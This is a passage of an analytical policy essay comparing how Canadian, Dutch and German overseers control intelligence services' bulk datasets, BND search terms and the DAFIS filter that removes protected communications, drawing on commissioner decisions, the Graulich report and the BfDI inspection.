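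Some delays had other causes. The Intelligence Commissioner (2023) described a foreign dataset that the director had already authorised when CSIS discovered a problem with the removal of health records. The problem appears to have delayed the file's submission to the commissioner. This delay is easier to defend because CSIS was dealing with a breach of the conditions for keeping the data.

CSIS could not query datasets awaiting approval except in an emergency, which limited the intrusion. But it kept personal data for years without independent approval. The delay also undermined its claim to need the data. By April 2023, CSIS had not queried the dataset approved in 2020, and for some time after the approval it had designated no employee to do so. This is probably the little-used dataset that CSIS applied to renew after five years.

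The commissioner was "unconvinced" that Parliament had intended such long delays, and NSIRA recommended a statutory time limit. The government's notes on the 2024 bill do not mention one. The bill does allow CSIS to exploit datasets in emergencies, as well as query them, if the director authorises it and the commissioner agrees. CSIS can therefore now run computational analysis in an emergency on a dataset still awaiting a decision.

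The omission is hard to justify because the Act already sets a deadline for the earlier steps. Under section 11.09, CSIS has until the 180th day to apply to the court or bring a foreign dataset to the attention of the minister or designate, and it must destroy the data if it misses that date. Parliament could have applied the same rule to the director.

### What the commissioner tests

The Intelligence Commissioner's *Decision and Reasons* (2025) concerns the first foreign dataset whose authorisation CSIS asked to renew. The public version does not show what the dataset contains. CSIS evaluated it in 2019, so it was probably one of the ten in the original backlog. The commissioner did not approve it until August 2024, for one year, and on 7 October 2025 he approved it for ten more years. CSIS can therefore hold the data until October 2035, about sixteen years after evaluating it.

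The director must conclude that the dataset is foreign, that keeping it is likely to assist CSIS, and that CSIS has met its duty to remove health information and Canadians' records. The commissioner reviews whether these conclusions are reasonable, using the standard that courts apply to administrative decisions, rather than deciding the questions afresh. He can approve the authorisation, refuse it or attach conditions.

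The director took "likely to assist" to mean a reasonable probability, which is more than a possibility but need not be more likely than not. The commissioner found this definition clear and acknowledged that the threshold is low. CSIS also reported how often it had queried the dataset during the past year and what it had found. At least some of the results had helped its investigations, which is better evidence of the dataset's usefulness than a prediction.

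The commissioner had limited the first approval to one year because of a gap in the record. In February 2022, CSIS had found working copies of data from several foreign datasets, some with information about Canadians, that it should not have kept. The commissioner learned of this in January 2024 from a letter about one of the other datasets. A briefing note attached to the letter listed a file whose name referred to this dataset and included the word "Canadians", but the application did not mention it.

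The file turned out to be empty. CSIS had known this since August 2023 and later acknowledged that it should have told the commissioner. His condition therefore exposed poor record-keeping but no breach involving this dataset. He could ask about the file only because its name happened to appear in an attachment. He reviews the papers that CSIS sends him, so it is hard for him to spot a problem that CSIS leaves out.

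One query raised a more substantial question about whether CSIS had used a foreign dataset to look for someone it knew counted as Canadian. Using a lead, CSIS had found two records about a permanent resident of Canada whom it believed to have links to a terrorist organisation. Permanent residents count as Canadians under the regime, so the records did not belong in a foreign dataset. CSIS removed and destroyed them and notified NSIRA. The commissioner could not tell whether staff had known the person's status before they searched, so he asked for an explanation, but he did not hold up the approval.

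He also examined how CSIS could update the dataset. CSIS may correct errors and add new records from the original source, as long as the records fit the dataset's subject and CSIS first applies the usual privacy checks to them. The commissioner reviews these rules in advance because an approval does not give CSIS "carte blanche" to change the dataset afterwards.

The argument for ten years was that the threat would probably remain a priority and the data would keep its value. The commissioner stressed that the maximum period was "not automatic", and he had asked for better reasons in an earlier case. The short first approval seems to have worked well, since within about a year CSIS had cleared up the missing information, reported on its queries and explained its test more clearly. The next compulsory review of this kind is due in 2035.

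None of the three conditions directly requires the director to weigh the value of a foreign dataset against how much it reveals about the people in it. A phone directory and a year of location data could both be authorised for ten years. The commissioner can question the reasons for a long authorisation, but the Act does not set shorter limits for more intrusive data.

### The first Canadian dataset in court

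CSIS applied to the Federal Court in 2021 to keep its first Canadian dataset. The judge was concerned that the approved classes were too broad, and said that "just about anything under the sun" could fall into one of them. CSIS replied that the regime had other safeguards, including tight access controls and a ban on querying or exploiting the data before approval.

That answer left out the period before CSIS applied the regime, when the ban on queries did not protect the data and staff looked up names from the dataset.

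The affidavit's denial that these were intelligence searches had caused concern inside CSIS. After seeing the wording in a draft, the head of the branch responsible for datasets suggested saying that staff had run checks under their ordinary powers, and that CSIS had ordered the checks to stop once it invoked the dataset regime. NSIRA concluded that CSIS should have told the court about the conflicting accounts and asked what staff were allowed to do before the regime applied.

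The judge authorised CSIS to keep the dataset. No one can know whether a fuller account would have changed that decision, but it might well have led to a ruling on the earlier period. When a court hears only from the service, it relies heavily on the service to disclose its own doubts.

The emergency searches that produced the partial name matches took place while the application was pending, with permission from the director and the commissioner. NSIRA found them extremely broad. Analysts allowed for many name variations and a very wide margin on dates of birth. They then looked for the full names in the operational database and found none.

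CSIS treated this lack of results as a further reason to keep the matches. By that reasoning, knowing little about a person strengthened the case for keeping their name. NSIRA recommended that CSIS destroy the records immediately.

The commissioner's approval did not prevent this because it covered only the decision to run emergency queries, and CSIS staff decided afterwards which results to keep. The duty to send NSIRA the authorisation, the results and an account of what CSIS did with them worked as a safeguard, but only after the names had entered the operational system.

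### Three Dutch access regimes

The Dutch procedure starts from the question that the Canadian conditions leave out, which is how much a dataset reveals. Before using a bulk dataset, the services must assess four kinds of information in it:

- Identifying data. A citizen service number with a full name intrudes more than a phone number alone.
- Location data. The services consider how precise the locations are and how often the data records them, so a home address weighs less than the movements of a mobile phone.
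- Network data, which shows who is in contact with whom and how often.
- Confidential content, such as emails, chats and private messages.

They also consider how accessible the data is to the public, although the CTIVD has doubts about how they apply this criterion.

The intelligence team that wants the dataset fills in a template and proposes an access regime. The legal department can change the proposal before it goes to the head of the service and then to the minister, who sets the regime. The services must notify the CTIVD, which can examine the decision, but its approval is not required.

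Under the standard regime, any employee who needs the data for their work may use it. The restricted regime limits access to teams with permission and to groups of staff whom the head of the service designates. A team's permission lasts up to 12 months and can be renewed. Under the strictly restricted regime, teams are also limited to searching for particular details, such as a phone number, and a team leader must first approve a written reason for each search.

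Decision-making on bulk datasets seems to work fairly well. CTIVD found that the services applied their rules of thumb consistently and that it could follow their reasoning in the great majority of cases. When both services separately assessed the same dataset, they proposed the same regime. They reported fewer than 5% of their decisions more than eight days late, and a minister signed every decision. However, CTIVD also found that some staff could access restricted datasets without permission.

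### Eighteen months, then a year at a time

How long the Dutch services can keep a bulk dataset depends on whether they used special powers to obtain it. If they did not, the head of the service must periodically consider whether to remove it. The review is due within 36 months for a dataset in the standard regime, 24 months for a restricted one and 12 months for a strictly restricted one. There is no maximum retention period, and the service does not need outside approval to keep the data. The CTIVD found that the services had missed some of these reviews.

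The services may use a dataset obtained by special powers for 18 months and must then destroy it, unless the minister grants an extension. Each extension lasts one year, and there is no limit on how many the minister can grant. The services must explain why they still need the dataset for an ongoing investigation, why its value justifies the intrusion, and why a less intrusive method would not work. The minister reports each extension to the CTIVD, which can issue a binding ruling that forces the services to destroy the data.

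These rules replaced a stricter but less workable system. The 2017 intelligence act required the services to assess the relevance of such data as soon as possible and within 18 months, and then to destroy whatever was irrelevant. This suits phone tap recordings, which staff can work through, but it suits bulk datasets poorly because the services keep them for reference.

The temporary act therefore dropped the duty to assess relevance quickly and let the services ask for more time, but it gave the CTIVD a veto over the extensions. As long as the CTIVD is willing to refuse them, a yearly decision on the whole dataset seems better than a relevance assessment that nobody can carry out properly.

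It is less clear why purchased data should be exempt from this control. A service can buy a leaked file that is just as revealing as one it obtained by hacking. According to the CTIVD, the legislature dealt only with the datasets for which the old relevance test caused problems, and did not try to create uniform rules. That explanation does little to justify the difference to the people whose data is included.

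A wider revision of the 2017 act is under way and will change the rules on bulk datasets again. In *Hoofdlijnennotitie wijziging Wiv 2017*, Bruins Slot and Ollongren (2023), then the interior and defence ministers, wanted the new system to be less complex. A single set of time limits, based on what a dataset reveals, would fit that aim.

### One phone directory, three timetables

Suppose CSIS and a Dutch service each obtain the same foreign phone directory on 1 February 2027 and want to keep it for as long as they can.

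CSIS has until 31 July 2027 to evaluate the directory and bring it to the director's attention. Under the 2019 rules, the deadline would have been 2 May. The director then has no deadline for making a decision. If he authorises retention in January 2028 and the commissioner approves it on 1 February, CSIS may keep the directory until 1 February 2038.

If the Dutch service got the directory from an agent, the 18-month period would end on 1 August 2028. To keep the data until February 2038, the service would need ten extensions, one every August from 2028 to 2037. If it bought the directory instead, the head of the service would have to review it by February 2030 and again in 2033 and 2036, assuming the standard regime and counting from the day of purchase.

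| | CSIS, foreign dataset | Dutch service, from an agent | Dutch service, purchased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision needed before normal use | Director and Intelligence Commissioner | Minister sets access regime | Minister sets access regime |
| First end date | 1 February 2038 | 1 August 2028 | None |
| Who decides on keeping it longer | Director and Intelligence Commissioner | Minister, with CTIVD able to overrule | Head of the service |
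| Binding independent checks on retention before 1 February 2038 | One | Ten | None |

If the directory listed Canadians, CSIS would have to apply to the Federal Court by 31 July 2027. An authorisation granted on 1 February 2028 could last until 2033, so CSIS would need a second one to keep the directory until 2038.

The Canadian system is better at stopping a weak case before anyone uses the data. CSIS has to show that the directory will probably help and that it has removed the records it is not allowed to hold. But after approval, the directory could become outdated or the threat could pass without anyone having to reconsider the approval. NSIRA can review the dataset in the meantime, but it can only make recommendations.

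Yearly extensions are more likely to reveal that a dataset has stopped being useful, because the service has to justify each extension. During the first 18 months, however, the service can use the directory without an independent decision that it should keep it. Ten extension requests could also become routine, particularly if each repeats the last. The Dutch system relies on the service to judge its own need for the purchased directory.

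### Datasets that reveal more together

These decisions mostly concern one dataset at a time, although analysts can combine datasets. The CTIVD found that the Dutch services normally assess each bulk dataset separately, without considering what else they hold. In a few cases they had assessed several together, apparently because the datasets contained similar data or because the services had acquired them at a similar time or in a similar way. The services had no clear policy on when to do this, and the law does not address it.

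Two datasets can reveal much more together than separately. A file of phone locations may contain numbers but no names. Matching it with a list of phone subscribers, which gives names and numbers but no locations, shows the movements of named people. Someone assessing either file alone would see little sign of this. The list might be in the standard regime even though it can be used to identify people in the location file.

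The CTIVD recommended a framework for deciding when to assess datasets together. This would help when a team already knows which datasets it wants to combine, but less so when the idea comes up during an investigation, perhaps years after the minister set the access regimes. The services also hold too many datasets for anyone to assess every possible combination in advance.

Canada has a similar gap. The law defines exploitation as analysis of "one or more collections of information", so it covers analysing datasets together. But the conditions for keeping a foreign dataset concern only the dataset in the application. The commissioner has dealt with the related problem of a single application that covers several datasets. The dataset he renewed in October 2025 was a collection of others, and he had insisted that the director define their common subject clearly. This requirement stops CSIS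 from putting unrelated files under one approval, but the commissioner still cannot tell from it what analysts will learn by searching the approved dataset alongside the rest of CSIS's holdings.

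## Checking the search terms the German foreign intelligence service uses

Canadian and Dutch overseers mostly examine files that a service already holds. In strategic surveillance, the important choice comes earlier, when the BND selects the search terms that determine whose communications it picks out of everyone's traffic. With a badly chosen term, the BND can collect a friendly government's email for years without anyone outside the service noticing.

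At its listening station in Bad Aibling, Bavaria, the BND ran search terms for the US National Security Agency (NSA), some of them aimed at European governments. It also ran its own search terms against EU and NATO partners. Parliament rewrote the law governing the BND in 2016 after an inquiry into the NSA's activities, and in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court found parts of the new law unconstitutional. The present system of outside control dates from that judgment.

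### One address, many search terms

Most selectors, such as phone numbers, email addresses and the numbers stored on SIM cards, identify one user of a communications service. The BND can also search for words in the content of messages, but it rarely does, because a word like "bomb" would match a huge number of irrelevant conversations. The system picks out a communication if its content or metadata contains at least one selector.

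Finding a single email address takes several selectors because software writes the address in different ways. An ordinary message might contain anna@example.org, while a web link replaces the @ sign with %40, giving anna%40example.org. Other programs encode it in other ways. When a BND employee enters an email address, the software generates up to about 20 versions and searches for them all.

This explanation comes from Kurt Graulich, a former federal administrative judge who examined the NSA's selectors in 2015. The public version of his report is in the German parliament's online archive. In telephony, the identifier and the selector are the same. For internet traffic, Graulich found that different spellings produced an average of about eight selectors per identifier. The figures from the affair therefore depend on which of the two is counted. For example, 2,195 internet identifiers belonging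 to public bodies in EU countries produced 22,024 selectors.

### Three stages at Bad Aibling

The BND and the NSA agreed in 2002 to intercept satellite communications together at Bad Aibling. The agreement required both to respect German and American law, and it allowed surveillance of European targets only on a few subjects. Most of the American staff left in 2012, but BND employees kept the system running under the same agreement.

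The BND regularly collected new selectors from the NSA and checked them before use. Until June 2008, employees checked them largely by hand, looking for German phone numbers and company names. Then the BND switched to DAFIS, a filter it had developed mainly to remove protected communications from its own intercepts. DAFIS checked new selectors every week and the full set every quarter.

| Stage | What DAFIS compared | What it could recognise | What it could miss |
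|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country codes and internet domains | Phone numbers starting with +49; addresses ending in .de or .bayern | A German with a foreign number or a .com address |
| 2 | A list of identifiers known to belong to protected people and organisations | Germans and German firms abroad, and foreigners living in Germany, if the BND already knew the identifier | Anyone whose identifier was not on the list |
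| 3 | A database of words associated with "German interests" | Companies, governments and institutions that staff had added | Anything staff had not thought of adding |

The second stage depended on what the BND happened to learn. Staff added an identifier when they came across one, but nobody routinely researched the phone numbers of Germans abroad. Graulich thought complete knowledge was impossible even in theory, and he was surely right.

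The third stage had a weaker basis because it relied on "German interests", a working term that employees had introduced themselves. The BND had not defined the term or issued instructions on how to apply it. By 2015 the term included the protection of EU and NATO states, but staff added European governments to the database only after discovering that the NSA was targeting them.

Suppose the NSA had submitted three selectors in 2010: a landline in Munich, the Kenyan mobile number of a German aid worker, and the email address of an official in a French ministry. The first stage would have stopped the landline. The mobile number would have passed unless the BND already knew whose it was. The French address would probably have passed all three stages, although the agreement prohibited most such targets.

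Graulich did not doubt that DAFIS was technically reliable, and pointed out that it could filter only what the BND had programmed it to filter. The problem was deciding what to look for, and a reliable filter with the wrong list can make a service overconfident.

BND staff also lacked the information to judge a selector. NSA analysts attached a reason to each one, but the BND could not read the reasons for internet selectors because the two services used different database systems. An employee could see an official's email address without learning whether the NSA suspected the official of smuggling weapons or just wanted to read the ministry's mail. Graulich considered this a serious failing and concluded that every selector in such a joint system needs a reason, and that two services should not start working together until both can read the reasons.

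### The 39,082 rejected selectors

By March 2015 the BND's list of rejected NSA selectors had 39,082 entries, of which 36,164 were for internet traffic and 2,918 for telephony. More than two thirds of the rejections concerned government bodies in EU countries. In some cases the NSA had submitted the email addresses of entire government offices. Graulich called this an obvious excess that the agreement did not cover.

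The BND noticed the problem long before it dealt with it properly. In late 2005, employees looking through the NSA's selectors found 73 phone numbers belonging to the aerospace companies EADS and Eurocopter, and the BND removed them in January 2006. The first recorded rejection of a selector for a public body in an EU state dates from July 2007. Staff apparently saw too few such cases to suspect a systematic breach of the agreement.

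Most of the European rejections date from August 2013 or later. That summer the press had reported that the NSA was spying on EU missions, and a BND manager asked an employee to look through the internet selectors. Over a few weeks, the employee picked out addresses with European domains, partly by hand and partly with software. Bad Aibling then rejected, in blocks, more than 2,000 addresses that the weekly check had let through for years.

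DAFIS stopped many of the 39,082 selectors within a week, so they never went into use. Others were in use for months before the BND withdrew them. Among the identifiers of people and organisations protected by the German constitution, 140 were active for up to about three months and 261 for longer. The database did not contain enough information to determine how long another 239 were active.

Nobody knows how many people this affected or what the NSA learned about them. The BND told Graulich that it usually could not tell whether a particular selector had produced any intercepts, because the system passed the results to the NSA and stored them only temporarily. Graulich informally invited the NSA to explain itself, but it did not accept.

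The total of 39,082 rejected selectors is also a poor measure of how often the NSA overstepped, because it reflects what the BND was looking for more than what the NSA wanted. The rejected selectors were well under 1% of those the NSA had supplied, which implies that it had supplied several million. The list includes false alarms and cases where the BND only had a suspicion, but it leaves out every improper selector that the BND failed to recognise, as well as some older rejections that were lost when staff reinstalled a database in 2008.

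### Who was allowed to see the list

The Bundestag's committee of inquiry asked for the lists as evidence. The government withheld them, citing the welfare of the state and its duty to consult the Americans, and gave the committee the rejected selectors only in unreadable form. It offered instead to appoint an independent expert to examine the lists. In June 2015 the committee decided what the expert should investigate, and in July the government signed a contract with Graulich.

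Graulich wrote one classified report for the Federal Chancellery, which supervises the BND, another for the committee, and a third for the public. The G10 Commission, which rules on interception involving communications in Germany, also asked whom the selectors had affected and whether anyone had told the commission or the BND's data protection officer about them. He answered some of its questions but did not answer others because they went beyond his assignment.

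The arrangement was open to objection because the government had appointed Graulich to investigate its own intelligence service. He worked for almost four months in the BND's new building in Berlin, with a BND lawyer available for questions throughout. He met Chancellery officials every week. His description of the technology relies on what the BND told him.

Graulich stressed that his contract left him free to choose his methods and reach his own conclusions. He said he worked in the BND's building because the material was secret. These points are reasonable, and he published figures that embarrassed both services. But his legal independence did not enable the committee to check his reading of a list that its members could not see.

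His judgment of the BND was arguably too kind. He wrote that it could have rejected all European selectors or insisted on examining each one first, but only if it had a well-founded distrust of the NSA, which he said it did not have before 2012. Yet he also reported that BND staff discovered the EADS numbers in 2005. Members of parliament with access to the list might have questioned more closely what the BND should have done after that.

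### The BND's own targets

In October 2015 the government told the parliamentary control panel (Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium), which oversees the intelligence services in secret, that the BND had run similar selectors of its own. This time elected members could see the material. Three of them, with a team of staff, went through a list of targets that the BND had switched off, picked out sensitive cases and examined the files behind them. The panel published its findings in *Öffentliche Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2016).

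The list contained about 3,300 targets with roughly 15,000 identifiers, all connected to EU or NATO states. More than two thirds of the targets were diplomatic missions. The list also included heads of state or government, ministers and their offices, and dozens of ministries.

The panel concluded that about a third of the targets were very probably lawful, mainly those linked to crisis countries or specific dangers. Of the rest, it found some plainly justified, such as companies the BND was investigating over weapons proliferation. It judged that a fairly large number could be lawful in particular circumstances and that another fairly large number probably were not.

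In some cases, the BND had a legitimate question but chose a poor target. It began monitoring the office of one head of state or government after a phone call about a kidnapping. The identifiers the panel examined produced no useful reports, but the BND kept them active. It also monitored an EU institution to learn about crisis countries, knowingly targeting at least one German citizen in the process. More than half of the resulting reports concerned daily news summaries.

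In such cases, the BND relied on a theory that Germans lose the constitutional protection of their communications when they act for a foreign organisation. The panel noted that this theory was largely unknown in case law and legal writing, and that even the theory could not justify targeting someone for working at an EU institution.

By contrast, the panel found nothing wrong with the monitoring of one private individual from a partner country, and even suggested that the BND consider resuming it. Because the members deliberately chose sensitive cases, their sample is weak evidence of how common improper monitoring was, but better evidence of how the BND made its decisions.

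Before activating a selector, the BND checked whether it plausibly fitted the government's list of intelligence priorities. That list was so broad that staff could connect almost any well-informed politician to some topic on it. The process did not require them to weigh the likely value of the information against the intrusion or the political damage. The BND had no written rules for the work and did not record the reason for each of its own selectors, so it later had to reconstruct many of the reasons from several databases. Reasons had existed for the NSA's selectors, but the BND could not read them.

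The Chancellery had known about the BND's targets since October 2013, two years before it properly informed the panel. The panel found that the government had broken its legal duty to report. It recommended that the head of the BND personally order any particularly sensitive targeting and that the Chancellery approve it. This would have made officials responsible for such decisions, but it would not have required anyone independent of the government to review them.

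### What the Constitutional Court required

Graulich had noted that lawyers disagreed about whether the German constitution protects foreigners abroad from surveillance by the BND. On 19 May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that it does. The privacy of communications and the freedom of the press are human rights, and the BND must respect them outside Germany too.

People abroad can hardly enforce these rights themselves, so the Court required independent oversight to make up for this. As Wetzling explains in *Bedingt kontrollfähig* (2024), the Court wanted both a court-like review in advance and an administrative check of what the BND then does. Together, the two must be able to cover the whole process.

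The Court did not demand advance approval of every search term. It accepted that the BND does not always have to choose its terms by the time it defines a measure. But it wanted the prior review to cover the choice of transmission routes, which determines whose traffic passes through the system. It also called for tighter limits on surveillance of groups such as journalists and lawyers.

### Which terms the Council approves

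The 2021 law gave both tasks to the Independent Control Council, which began work in January 2022. Its court-like part decides on surveillance measures as a whole. The BND must state the purpose of a measure, which can be to inform the government about foreign affairs or to detect dangers such as terrorism and cyberattacks early. It does not have to list the individual search terms. A term needs the Council's separate approval only if it targets someone in a specially protected group.

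| Whom the search term targets | Basic rule | Does the Council approve the term in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| German citizens, and people or organisations in Germany | Prohibited in foreign surveillance; separate rules apply to interception involving Germany | No, because the BND may not use it for this purpose |
| Journalists, lawyers and clergy abroad | Prohibited, unless facts suggest involvement in certain crimes or the BND needs the data to prevent serious dangers | Yes |
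| EU citizens, EU institutions and public bodies in EU states | Restricted, with exceptions | Yes |
| Other people and organisations abroad | Allowed if the term serves an approved measure | No |

A selector for a French ministry, which passed easily through Bad Aibling, would now need the Council's approval. This is a considerable improvement, but the list of protected groups is still short. Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling point out that it omits doctors, social workers and members of parliament, although German criminal procedure allows them to refuse to testify about confidential conversations.

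The BND also decides who belongs to a protected group. A lawyer with a practice is fairly easy to classify, but a blogger who reports on corruption without an employer is harder. According to the government's explanation of the bill, the detailed criteria for recognising journalists belong in a secret internal regulation. If BND staff decide that the blogger is not a journalist, a search term aimed at the blogger does not go to the Council for approval. As with the Dutch rules on bulk datasets, the safeguard depends on the service recognising that it applies.

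The law also lets the BND collect content without any search terms to test a network or find new terms. These "suitability tests" need no independent approval. The BND's president or a deputy must order a network test in writing, but the law does not require a written order for a test of search terms. The Council can therefore approve a measure whose search terms came from collection it had no say in.

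### Six-digit numbers and spot checks

The main outside check on ordinary search terms comes after the BND has started using them, when the Council's administrative part can inspect them at random. During the court case, the BND disclosed that it uses a six-digit number of terms. Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling consider manual spot checks largely ineffective at that scale. The law requires automated checks only for terms that the BND sends to foreign services.

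Elisabeth Steiner, a member of the Council, wrote in articles that Wetzling quotes that the prior review cannot achieve the depth the Constitutional Court wanted, which resembles that of a court examining an individual case. When the Council decides, it cannot foresee how many people the measure will affect or who they are. Steiner also argued that German law falls short of the European Court of Human Rights' standard, under which an application should name the search terms or at least their categories.

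The case for the government's approach is mainly practical. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each term, 100,000 terms would take one person about five years, and a million would take about fifty. During a kidnapping, the BND may need to add a phone number within hours. A Council that had to approve thousands of terms a week would probably stop reading them carefully. The Constitutional Court's decision not to require advance approval of every term supports this view.

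These are good reasons not to approve every term individually, but they don't justify leaving the categories out of an application. The BND could tell the Council that it wants to monitor suspected arms dealers, the staff of a certain ministry and the relatives of a militia leader, without listing any phone numbers. The Council could then ask why the BND needs to monitor the relatives. This would add little work and give the Council a clearer idea of who its decision affects.

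The workload is also no reason why later checks have to be manual. If one term in a thousand is improper, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. Sorting all the terms by domain or country code would be far more likely to reveal a cluster of foreign ministries, as the BND employee's search in August 2013 did. An inspector could also group the different spellings of an address and review them together.

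Such searches would still miss a target whose identifier looks ordinary. To judge whether a particular Kenyan mobile number should be monitored, an inspector needs to know why the BND chose it. Better software can't replace a written record of that reason, and both selector affairs showed how easily a service can end up without one.

The BND told the Constitutional Court that it collected about 270,000 human communications a day, such as phone calls and chat messages, and that its staff forwarded about 260 of them, or roughly one in 1,000, to the relevant departments. Some irrelevant collection is inevitable when a service is looking for rare information, but with so few communications forwarded, it is important to find out which search terms mostly collect irrelevant ones.

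If the Council's inspectors find an unlawful practice, they can't immediately order the BND to stop. According to Wetzling, they must first hear the BND and then, if it does not fix the problem, let the Chancellery comment. They can refer the case to the court-like part once the Chancellery has responded or three months have passed. That part must hear the Chancellery again before it makes a binding decision. This is a slow way to stop an improper search term if the BND keeps using it in the meantime.

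The two parts of the Council have also had trouble working together. Some members of the court-like part indicated that they learned too little about the inspectors' work and had too few chances to accompany them. Two federal judges decided to leave at the end of March 2024, partly out of disappointment with how the oversight worked in practice. Contact with the inspectors matters because members who approve a measure without seeing its search terms can learn whether they judged it correctly only from the people who inspect those terms later.

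## Testing the filters that remove protected communications

A cable that carries foreign traffic also carries the communications of Germans and of people in Germany, and the BND has to remove these before it applies its search terms. It does this with DAFIS, the filter it also used to check the NSA's selectors. An inspector can read through a list of search terms, but a traffic filter's mistakes are harder to find because a German's message that the filter mistakes for foreign looks like any other foreign message.

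There appears to be no public figure for how many protected communications DAFIS misses. The government has disclosed how many missed communications BND staff later noticed, and outside experts have estimated the filter's overall accuracy, but neither number gives the total missed.

### Why the BND has to separate the traffic

When both people communicating are foreigners abroad, the BND can search their traffic in bulk under the BND Act. If only one of them is German or in Germany, it needs the G10 Commission's permission under a separate law, the Article 10 Act. If both are German or in Germany, the BND may not monitor them in bulk.

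The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020), the Constitutional Court's ruling on the BND, holds that surveillance without specific grounds is an exceptional power, which only the gathering of foreign intelligence can justify. As a reason for banning search terms aimed at Germans, the Court noted that German authorities can act against Germans far more easily than against foreigners abroad. The same risk exists when the BND intercepts a German's communications by accident.

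Internet traffic does not follow these legal categories. Kurz, Engling and Rehak (2019) explained this to the Court in *Stellungnahme an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zum BND-Gesetz und zur Ausland-Ausland-Fernmeldeaufklärung*, written on behalf of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Data travelling from the United States to Morocco may pass through Frankfurt, and a video call may go out through London and come back through Frankfurt.

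The BND had already had this problem in Operation Eikonal, in which it and the NSA tapped Deutsche Telekom cables. According to *Bulk interception by Germany's BND and what the Constitutional Court said about it* (2020), a post on the Electrospaces blog, the BND realised it could not fully separate foreign from domestic communications, and the operation ended in 2008. A year later it began tapping DE-CIX, a large internet exchange in Frankfurt. Six of the 25 providers whose cables it monitored there were German companies with almost entirely domestic traffic.

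The 2016 law prohibited the BND from collecting Germans' communications under its foreign surveillance powers. The BND took this to mean that it could capture everything as long as it then filtered out protected communications, where possible, without examining the content. The Court accepted this approach to the extent that the capture is technically unavoidable.

### From the cable to the analyst

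The BND filters the captured data automatically. Its systems first sort the data by type and discard what is useless for technical reasons, such as video streams. DAFIS then checks the rest for German country codes and domains, for identifiers on the BND's list of protected people and organisations, and for IP addresses that appear to be in Germany. It ran the first two of these checks on the NSA's selectors as well. One entry on the protected list was the domain of a fire brigade in Ingolstadt, Bavaria.

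The system compares the content of the remaining communications with the search terms and deletes whatever does not match. Staff then review the matches, and this is the only stage at which a person can notice that a caller is German. They are also supposed to look out for intimate conversations and for communications with lawyers or journalists.

The BND stores all the metadata that DAFIS lets through, whether or not it matches a search term, and analyses it mainly by computer. Under the 2016 law it could keep this data for up to six months. If DAFIS wrongly lets through the record of a German's phone call, it may well be that nobody ever looks at the record closely enough to notice.

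There was also no human review when the BND automatically passed intercepts to the NSA. Graulich's report for the Deutscher Bundestag describes a second DAFIS check on captured content at Bad Aibling before the BND forwarded it. A German's call that both checks missed could therefore reach the NSA without anyone at the BND having listened to it.

### Where each signal fails

| Signal | Protected communication it can miss | Foreign communication it can wrongly flag |
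|---|---|---|
| Country code | A German in Syria with a Syrian number | A foreigner abroad with a German SIM card |
| Domain | A German with a gmail.com address | A foreigner abroad with a .de address |
| IP location | Someone in Germany whose connection runs through a foreign data centre | A foreigner abroad whose connection runs through a German server |
| List of known identifiers | Anyone the BND has not listed | The new owner of a listed phone number |
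| Human review | A German whose conversation does not reveal it | A foreigner whom staff take for a German |

Telephone traffic is easier to filter, because a number normally belongs to a known subscriber. But the German government acknowledged in internal documents that no filter could recognise a German calling from a Syrian number, so someone has to listen to the call to find out.

IP addresses are less reliable. Kurz and colleagues point out that an IP address shows where a device sits in a network, which may not match its physical location. Commercial databases match addresses to places, but they are incomplete. When one company sells a block of addresses to another, the databases can take weeks or months to show the new location.

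Public Wi-Fi also makes traffic harder to classify. A passenger on a German train may use a hotspot whose operator routes all its traffic through a data centre abroad. Someone monitoring the cable might see that a user has opened web.de, a German email and news site, but not whether the user is German or whether they are reading email or the news.

People can also hide their location deliberately with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere. Journalists and activists do this more than most people to guard against surveillance, so the filters are more likely to put them in the wrong category. They can then lose legal protection they would otherwise have had.

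Encryption also hides information that could help the filters recognise Germans' communications. When somebody uses a messenger such as Skype, the BND may see only that the service is in use. Filtering errors matter less for the content, which the BND cannot easily read, but the metadata can still enter its databases with no sign that it concerns a German.

DAFIS combines several signals, so it can still recognize protected communications when one signal fails. For example, a German who writes from a Gmail account at home still has a German IP address. The people most at risk of being missed are those for whom all the signals fail, such as a German aid worker who lives abroad and uses a local phone and a Gmail address.

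Kurz and colleagues concluded that no automatic filter could reliably protect every German. Better sorting would require a closer look at the content, which is the intrusion the filter is meant to prevent. They argue convincingly that errors happen, but their argument can't be used to estimate how often, and they acknowledged that the filters were not entirely ineffective.

### What the BfDI found at Bad Aibling

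After Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance in 2013, Peter Schaar, then the data protection commissioner, sent staff to inspect Bad Aibling. His successor, Andrea Voßhoff, had the station inspected again in October 2014. She sent a secret legal assessment to the BND and the Chancellery in March 2016, and the news site netzpolitik.org published it that September.

Meister reported in *German Federal Intelligence Service BND Violates Laws And Constitution By The Dozen* that the 60-page assessment listed 18 serious violations of the law and made 12 formal complaints. The BfDI usually makes about that many in a year against all federal authorities combined. A formal complaint obliges an authority to respond, but the BfDI could not order the BND to stop.

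Voßhoff found that DAFIS had "substantial systemic deficits". It did not recognise everyone the constitution protects, so the BND had unlawfully processed the communications of protected people.

She also identified a dilemma with the list of known identifiers. To protect a German with a foreign email address, the BND would need to have stored the address beforehand, and the law at the time did not allow it to keep such records. A complete list would improve the filter, but it would also be a bulk dataset of the private contact details of people in whom the BND has no interest, and many people would not want an intelligence service to hold it.

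DAFIS was one of seven databases that the BND had set up without the formal order that the law required. Voßhoff concluded that the BND had to delete the data in all seven immediately. Taken literally, her conclusion would also have meant deleting the list of protected identifiers, at least until the BND had set up the database properly.

Much of the assessment concerns what the inspectors could not check. For example, they tried to view the records of protected people in VERAS 6, a large metadata database. The system could display at most about 15,000 results, and searches covering 90 days, 30 days and even a single day all exceeded this limit.

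That result suggests that the metadata could include many protected people. It is not enough to calculate DAFIS's miss rate, because Meister's account does not explain how the system identified the records or whether DAFIS should have removed all of them.

The inspectors could not use logs to investigate further because the BND did not know what VERAS 6 logged and had no technical means of reading or analysing it. About two weeks before the October inspection, the BND had also deleted all VERAS records more than 60 days old, although the system was designed to keep them for up to 90. The BND refused to let the inspectors see the NSA's selectors or enter the building where it exchanged data with the Americans.

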